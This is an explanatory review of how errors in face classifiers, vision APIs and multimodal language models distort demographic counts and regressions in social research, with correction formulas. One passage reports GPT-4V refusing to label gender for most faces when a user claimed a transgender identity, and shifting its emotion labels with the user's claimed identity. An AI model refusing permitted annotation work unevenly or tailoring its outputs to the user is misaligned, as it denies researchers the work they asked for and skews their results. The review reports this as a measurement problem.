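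No published retest from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the labels that these services give to women and men. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues published *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* in 2025 but wrote it for a 2023 conference. They tested Amazon and Clarifai on 400 faces, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Clarifai gave 316 labels about looks to the 200 women and 135 to the 200 men, so the pattern from 2018 had persisted for at least a few years. Both services correctly identified the gender of only 85% of the men with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other men.

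Vendors can change a service without notice, so old results are a poor guide to its current behaviour. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) sent the same 6,680 images to one vision service repeatedly, and the labels or confidence scores changed for 331 of them. HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on a company blog, reports a more extreme change. Google's filter for unsuitable content flagged 17 of 552 images in February 2025 and 436 of the same images a year later, nearly all of them harmless. This is one user's test and did not concern labels on people, but it is a reason to repeat any check at the time of use.

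Researchers still rely on such tools. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), a study of how Google's image search represents Holocaust victims, used Amazon's service to record people's gender, age and emotions. It justified the choice by citing earlier work in which the service performed about as well as human coders at tasks such as counting people and identifying their gender. That earlier work supports the study's gender data more than its emotion data, because all three services in the Congress study applied the label "smile" unevenly.

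Other researchers have moved to multimodal language models. *Adapting Public Personas* (2025) used them to label US legislators' images and found that conservatives' pictures were more formal. If a model recognised men's suits as formal more readily than women's dresses, the party with more men would appear more formal even if members of both parties dressed equally formally.

*Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026) applied a newer method to 103,920 Facebook images from members of Congress to detect flags, formal clothing and similar details. To evaluate the method, two trained coders annotated a random sample of 105 images. If a quarter of those came from congresswomen, there would be about 26 images for testing whether the method detects formal clothing as reliably in their pictures as in men's, and some of the 26 would show no formal clothing.

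## Face classifiers as measuring tools in social research

To count how many women or how many Black people appear in a collection of news, social media or AI-generated images, researchers use face classifiers more often than labelling services, which describe a whole picture. A detector finds the faces, a classifier assigns each one a gender, race and age group, and the researcher adds up the labels. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one group than on another, the count can show a false difference or hide a real one.

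Some of these tools are commercial services, such as Face++. Others are free, including the Python package DeepFace and FairFace, a classifier trained on a dataset of the same name. CLIP can do the same job zero-shot, and multimodal language models can do it with just a written question as the prompt.

### FairFace and its seven race categories

Most large face datasets of the 2010s showed mainly White people. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built a more balanced one, *FairFace*, mostly from Flickr pictures. They paid crowdworkers to label a random sample of 7,125 faces and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures. They adjusted how many pictures they took from each country based on these estimates, and stopped using US and European ones once they had enough White faces. The finished dataset has 108,501 faces.

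FairFace's seven race categories are White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US census categories and divided them further. They treated Latino as a race that can be judged from a face, although many people consider it an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group.

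Three crowdworkers labelled each face in FairFace, and a label counted if at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, three more labelled the face, and the researchers discarded it if those three also disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces on which it differed from the crowdworkers. The labels therefore record how other people perceived each face. Because the most ambiguous faces are missing, a classifier will probably do better on FairFace than on a random set of photographs.

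Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a network on the dataset and tested it on 21,000 faces from three other sources: tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela; photographs from news outlets; and pictures of protests and other gatherings. The table gives the percentage of faces the network labelled correctly, averaged over the three sources.

| Group | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8 | 96.2 |
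| Black | 81.5 | 94.7 |
| East Asian | 76.4 | 90.3 |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2 | 98.5 |
| Indian | 61.1 | 96.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6 | 91.3 |
| Latino | 24.7 | 97.1 |

The classifier classifies gender about equally well in most groups, but it labels three out of four Latino faces as another race. It assigns the right age group to only 53.6% of faces, and its accuracy on gender falls to 83.3% for children under 10.

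Balanced training data gives a classifier enough examples of each category, but it cannot make the categories look different. People also struggle to tell some of them apart. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), 19 people judged race from faces. They identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones.

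### Counting people in AI-generated images

Many recent demographic counts concern image generators, because a researcher can produce thousands of pictures from one prompt and see which kinds of people appear by default. Generated faces also do not belong to real people, so a label cannot contradict someone's identity as it can with a photograph. Researchers can measure only how the face looks to others.

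AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, studied Stable Diffusion XL. They trained their own classifier on FairFace, using features from a pre-trained face network. In 10,000 pictures generated for the prompt "a photo of a person", the classifier labelled 65% of the people as men, 47% as White, 33% as Black, 5% as Indian and 3% as Asian. In a further 10,000 pictures for each of 32 occupations, women made up 99% of the nurses and 5% of the doctors.

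In validation tests on FairFace photographs, with the two Asian categories merged, the classifier was right about race 78% of the time and about gender 94% of the time. On generated pictures whose prompts named a race or a gender, it scored 88% for race and 100% for gender. The second test probably overstates its accuracy on faces from neutral prompts, because a prompt for "a Middle Eastern person" brings out the generator's stereotype, which is easy to classify. The same study found that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes.

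AlDahoul and colleagues also ran the classifier on 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the web dataset used to train the generator. It classified 63% of the people as White and found equal numbers of men and women, and they concluded that the training data could not fully explain the generator's biases. This is convincing for gender. A classifier that mislabels 6% of faces can shift a share by at most 6 percentage points, and the gap between 50% men in the training images and 65% in the generated ones is much larger. For race, the classifier mislabels 22% of FairFace photographs and 12% of generated faces, so its errors could account for the whole gap between 63% White people in the training images and 47% in the generated ones.

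Wei and colleagues used the FairFace classifier on 56,000 faces from eight image generators, four Western and four Chinese. Each generator produced 1,000 faces for a neutral prompt and 1,000 for each of six emotions. For six of the generators, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the neutral faces, but would have made up about 5.3% if the faces had matched the world's population. Prompts for sadness, anger, fear and disgust raised the share of men.

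The validation was more thorough than in most such studies. On standard photographs, FairFace classified gender correctly 97% of the time and race 90% of the time, after the researchers merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people into "Others". They then tested it on generated faces whose prompts named the gender, race and age, and repeated the test for each emotion. Merging the categories made the race labels more reliable, but it also means the study cannot show whether generators leave out Latinos or Indians in particular.

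*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used DeepFace to count people in 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as men. Across both generators, it labelled 96.4% of people as white. The study treats these labels as consistent proxies, not ground truth, so its conclusions depend on how accurately DeepFace classifies generated faces.

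### How much the choice of tool matters

*Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) tested tools from Face++, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on several datasets. Every tool except IBM's was more than 90% accurate on gender, and all four estimated age poorly. Only Face++ labelled race, and it was also over 90% accurate, but on a set of high-quality pictures. Jung and colleagues advised researchers to compare several tools and check the results by hand. A tool with high overall accuracy can also have a high error rate for one group, as Face++ did in the Gender Shades audit.

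Kärkkäinen and Joo made a cleaner comparison by training the same network on four datasets and testing each version on the same faces from outside those datasets. The table shows the percentage labelled correctly. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of people each version would label as women in a collection that is exactly half women.

| Training data | Women | Men | Reported share of women |
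|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.0 | 95.9 | 50 |
| UTKFace | 84.3 | 93.1 | 46 |
| LFWA+ | 62.0 | 94.3 | 34 |
| CelebA | 94.7 | 82.9 | 56 |

A researcher using the LFWA+ version would conclude that women are badly under-represented, while one using the CelebA version would conclude that they are the majority. The LFWA+ version also recognised only 43% of Black women as women, compared with 68% of White women.

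In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared seven tools that researchers have used or could use to audit image generators. They made 6,000 pictures with three generators, using 100 prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two people labelled every picture and set aside about 12% as unclear because they showed nobody, several people or a hidden face.

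Lyu and colleagues measured a generator's gender bias as follows:

bias score = average over prompts of |men − women| ÷ (men + women)

The score is 0 if every prompt yields equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if each prompt yields only one gender. The table gives each tool's accuracy in per cent, the percentage of clear pictures it kept, and the bias score it produced for a generator called Dreamlike. The score based on human labels is 0.631.

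| Tool | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Clear pictures kept | Dreamlike's bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7 | 94.3 | 19.1 | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5 | 37.4 | 66.2 | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 63.7 | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 98.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 | 0.594 |
| MiVOLO | 98.8 | 81.4 | 98.9 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 98.7 | 88.3 | 98.4 | 0.596 |

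Every tool was more accurate on men than on women. Women made up about 28% of the people in the clear pictures, and Face++'s error rates imply that it would report about 23%.

CLIP-Prob, a version of CLIP that discards any picture for which its confidence is below 90%, had the most accurate gender labels but produced the least accurate bias score. It overstated Dreamlike's bias by 27%, enough to move that generator from the least biased of the three to the second most biased. The discarding is a likely cause, because chance raises the score more when there are fewer pictures. Each prompt had 20 pictures, and CLIP-Prob kept about one in five of the clear ones. A generator that drew men and women equally often would score about 0.18 by chance with 20 pictures per prompt, and about 0.38 with four.

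An overall score can also look accurate because errors cancel out. MiVOLO, a network that estimates age and gender, came within 1% of the true score for Stable Diffusion XL. But when Lyu and colleagues scored each prompt separately, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), MiVOLO was off by an average of 0.158 and FairFace by 0.092. FairFace would be the better choice for a study of how a generator draws nurses or lawyers.

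The researchers then combined a face detector, a filter for pictures of several people, and CLIP into a tool that came within 1.3% of the human score for all three generators. They designed it after studying the other tools' errors on these pictures and tested it on the same pictures, so it may do less well on new ones.

For race, the set of categories matters as much as the tool. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested possible labelling models on 1,000 generated pictures, using ten trained annotators' labels as the correct answers. CLIP was right about race 71.4% of the time. InternVL, a multimodal language model, scored 74.3%, and 98.6% after fine-tuning on FairFace. But the test used only four categories: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. It left out Latino, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people, including the two groups that FairFace's own classifier recognises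 least often. On FairFace photographs with all seven categories, AlDahoul and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64% for CLIP, 72% for FairFace's classifier and 73% for their own.

Leaving out a category can also distort the counts of the others, because people who belong in it get another label or none. In *BiasIG*, the fine-tuned model labelled 95% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "an attractive person" as White. A tool with more categories might have labelled some of them differently.

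### Multimodal language models as annotators

A multimodal language model can label gender, age or emotion without training on those categories. *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4V with DeepFace on 87 images about vaccination or climate change from YouTube and TikTok. Each image showed one face, which trained researchers had labelled. GPT-4V recognised 96% of the women and 97% of the men, compared with 44% and 42% for DeepFace.

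DeepFace's result is suspiciously bad, because random guessing would get about half the faces right. A fault in the set-up, such as labels matched to the wrong files, could explain it. The test is therefore poor evidence of how well DeepFace usually works, though it is good evidence that GPT-4V could label gender in these images.

GPT-4V did much worse on emotions. It recognised none of the angry, frightened or sad faces, and its labels were mostly "happy" or "neutral". Researchers who relied on it could have concluded that nobody in climate videos looks angry. FER, a package made for recognising emotions, found 42% of the angry faces and 50% of the sad ones, but most of the faces it labelled angry or sad were neither.

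The wording of the prompt also changed the answers. Luo, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4V label 630 more images, using prompts in which the user claimed a particular race and gender. When the user claimed to be a White transgender person, GPT-4V refused to label the gender of 56% of the faces, far more than when the user claimed to be a man or a woman. If refusals are more common for some faces than others, they distort a count just as wrong labels do.

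GPT-4V's emotion labels changed even more. When the user claimed no identity, it labelled 13% of women's pictures happy and 29% neutral. When the user claimed to be a White man, the figures were 59% and 28%. Part of the difference comes from missing answers, since GPT-4V gave only about 48% of the pictures any of the seven emotion labels when the user claimed no identity. But the ratio of happy to neutral faces also rose, from less than a half to more than two. GPT-4V is an early model of its kind, and its successors may be more consistent. Researchers who use such models can publish the exact prompt and the number of refusals so that others can check for this effect.

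Newer models can fail in ways that an average score doesn't show. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video. The faces came from Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on the second dataset. Age estimates counted as correct within five years, and skin type estimates within one step on the Fitzpatrick scale.

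| Attribute | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 48.8 |
| Age | 63.1 | 52.5 | 46.5 | 42.8 |
| Country, out of six | 83.2 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Skin type | 87.8 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Skin type, darkest group only | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Qwen scored 50% on skin type by answering "type III" for 99.8% of the people in the test. The scoring allowed an error of one step, so that answer counted as correct for everyone of types II, III and IV, who made up half the test. If a researcher used Qwen to measure skin tone in advertising, almost every campaign would seem to show people of medium skin tone.

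Qwen's errors on nationality followed a similar pattern. It answered "USA" for 67% of the people, although equal numbers came from each of the six countries. Phi did no better than chance at identifying country. Gemini was much more accurate than the three open models, which are small (3 to 5.6 billion parameters). All four models date from 2025, so the figures do not show what the best current models can do.

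### A false gap and how to correct it

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how often White and Black women appear in a newspaper's photographs. In fact, women are 40% of the White people pictured and 40% of the Black people. The tool recognises 98% of the White women but only 70% of the Black women, and labels 1% of the men in each group as women. It will report these shares of women:

- White people: 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 1% = 39.8%
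- Black people: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 1% = 28.6%

The researcher would find a gap of 11 percentage points that comes entirely from the tool, and might conclude that the newspaper neglects Black women in particular.

The same tool can hide a real difference. If women were 56% of the Black people pictured and still 40% of the White people, its estimate would be just under 40% for both groups.

A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards. Let p be the true share of women, TPR the share of women whom the tool labels as women, and FPR the share of men whom it labels as women. The observed share is:

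observed share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the White people this is (0.398 − 0.01) ÷ (0.98 − 0.01) = 0.40. For the Black people it is (0.286 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.40, so the false gap disappears. The correction has to use each group's own rates, because a single average rate would leave much of the gap in place.

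To estimate those rates, researchers can label a random sample of their own pictures by hand. The sample must include enough people from the group the classifier misclassifies most often. With 100 Black women, the measured TPR could by chance fall anywhere from about 61% to 79%, and the corrected share from 35% to 46%. With 1,000 Black women, the range for the corrected share narrows to about 38% to 42%. Women are 40% of the Black people in this example, so researchers would need to label about 2,500 Black people's faces to find 1,000 women.

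The example assumes that the researcher knows everyone's race. If the tool also labels race, the correction needs a table showing how often people of each true group receive each label. In matrix form, the observed shares equal this table times the true shares, so multiplying the observed shares by the table's inverse recovers the true ones. This works well if the tool separates the groups clearly. But if it labels Latino and Middle Eastern faces in nearly the same way, a small error in the table can cause a large error in the result. Merging such groups, as Wei and colleagues did, makes the result more stable but less detailed.

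### Why errors can bias a regression in either direction

Researchers often go beyond counting and use the labels in a regression, which estimates how one variable depends on others. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that the common assumption that classification errors can only weaken an effect holds for a linear regression with one predictor and random errors, but not in general.

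Suppose posts that show a woman get 10 more likes than posts that show a man, and each gender appears in half the posts. A face classifier recognises 70% of the women and labels 1% of the men as women. Then 98.6% of the posts labelled "woman" show a woman, but so do 23.3% of those labelled "man". The difference is 75.3 percentage points, so a regression on these labels estimates an effect of about 7.5 likes instead of 10.

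When a regression includes a second variable, such as a post's topic, errors in the gender labels can make that variable appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose women appear in 80% of fashion posts and 20% of political posts, and topic has no influence on likes. Among posts that the tool labels "man", about 55% of the fashion posts actually show a woman, compared with 7% of the political ones. Because posts showing women get more likes in this example, the fashion posts in this group will get almost 5 more likes on average. A regression that controls for the tool's gender labels will attribute part of that difference to topic. The tool's error rates are the same for both topics here, so even errors unrelated to topic can exaggerate its effect.

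Errors that differ by group can bias the result in any direction. In the newspaper example, a regression of "woman" on race would make Black people appear 11 percentage points less likely to be women, when the true difference is zero.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a text classifier. They took 448,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity and ran them through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels as the outcome in a regression, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. With the human ratings, they detected no relationship. When they used the classifier's labels as a predictor instead, they failed to detect a relationship that appeared with the human ratings.

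A hand-labelled sample can correct regressions as well as counts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a maximum likelihood method that fits two models together, one for the relationship of interest and one for how the tool's errors depend on the true label and the other variables. The hand-labelled items have both a true label and the tool's label. For every other item, the method weights each possible true label by its probability.

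In simulations, this method was the only one of four that worked for both random and systematic errors in both predictors and outcomes. Its developers chose the situations to simulate, so independent tests would be useful. Few researchers correct their results. Of 48 studies that classified text automatically, 85% reported accuracy measures such as precision or recall, but only one used an error correction method.

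### When the correction fails

The most tempting shortcut, taking error rates from a published test instead of labelling a new sample, can produce a misleading correction. Suppose the researcher in the newspaper example uses rates from a test on studio portraits, in which the tool recognised 90% of Black women. The correction then gives (0.286 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 31%, which leaves most of the false gap in place and makes it look more trustworthy.

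Published accuracy rates for the same classifier often differ substantially between datasets. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier correctly identified the race of 51% of Southeast Asian people in the protest pictures but only 15% in the news photographs. In Elobaid's study, Phi identified gender correctly 95.4% of the time on the first set of Casual Conversations videos and 48.8% on the second. CLIP's gender accuracy was 95% on the pictures that Lyu and colleagues generated and 87% on those in *BiasIG*.

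DeepFace is an extreme case. On the YouTube and TikTok images, it labelled 44% of women and 58% of men as women. A tool with those rates would always report a share of women between 44% and 58%. Yet DeepFace reported a share of 93.7% for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, so its error rates on those pictures must have been different. Correcting that figure with the YouTube and TikTok rates gives −255%. A researcher would see that this result is impossible, but most wrong error rates produce plausible results.

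The correction also works only if everyone has a true label among the tool's categories. Non-binary people have none in a tool that offers only "man" and "woman", so the formula divides them between the two. If onlookers label the sample by hand, the corrected figure describes perceived gender, not how the people pictured identify. Similarly, if the people pictured do not accept FairFace's seven race categories, a larger sample will not make the count a measure of their identity.

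### Comparing conditions with one tool

Researchers who cannot label a large sample can still learn something by comparing two conditions, such as two prompts or two years, with the same tool. If the error rates are the same in both, the formula for the observed share gives:

observed change = (TPR − FPR) × true change

For any tool better than chance, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so the observed change has the right direction and the true change is at least as large. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, DeepFace labelled 0.8% of GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a human being" as women, compared with 72.5% for "someone". The exact shares are uncertain, but the choice of word almost certainly made a large difference.

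This reasoning does not hold for comparisons between groups. In the newspaper example, using a single tool throughout still produced a false gap, because its error rates differed between Black and White women.

A classifier's error rate can also differ between the conditions a study compares. A tool might mistake angry women for men more often than smiling women, which would raise the measured share of men in angry pictures even if the generator produced the same proportion of men for both emotions. Wei and colleagues checked for this by generating faces of a known gender with each emotion. FairFace correctly classified at least 97% of the women for every emotion, so such mistakes could explain only a small part of any large shift towards men.

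Failure to detect faces can also skew results. Wei and colleagues replaced any picture in which the detector found no face. For fear, they replaced 29% of the pictures from one generator and 21% from another, often because people's hands covered their faces. If those generators drew women in that pose more often than men, the replacements would have raised the share of men among the frightened people. The other six generators lost fewer than 6% of their pictures this way, so the replacements cannot explain the pattern in all eight.

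Over longer periods, the quality of the pictures may change. A study of women in newspapers from 1990 to 2020 would compare small, grainy scans with sharp digital photographs, and a tool may recognise women less often in the scans. Labelling a few hundred faces from each decade would show whether the error rates had changed.
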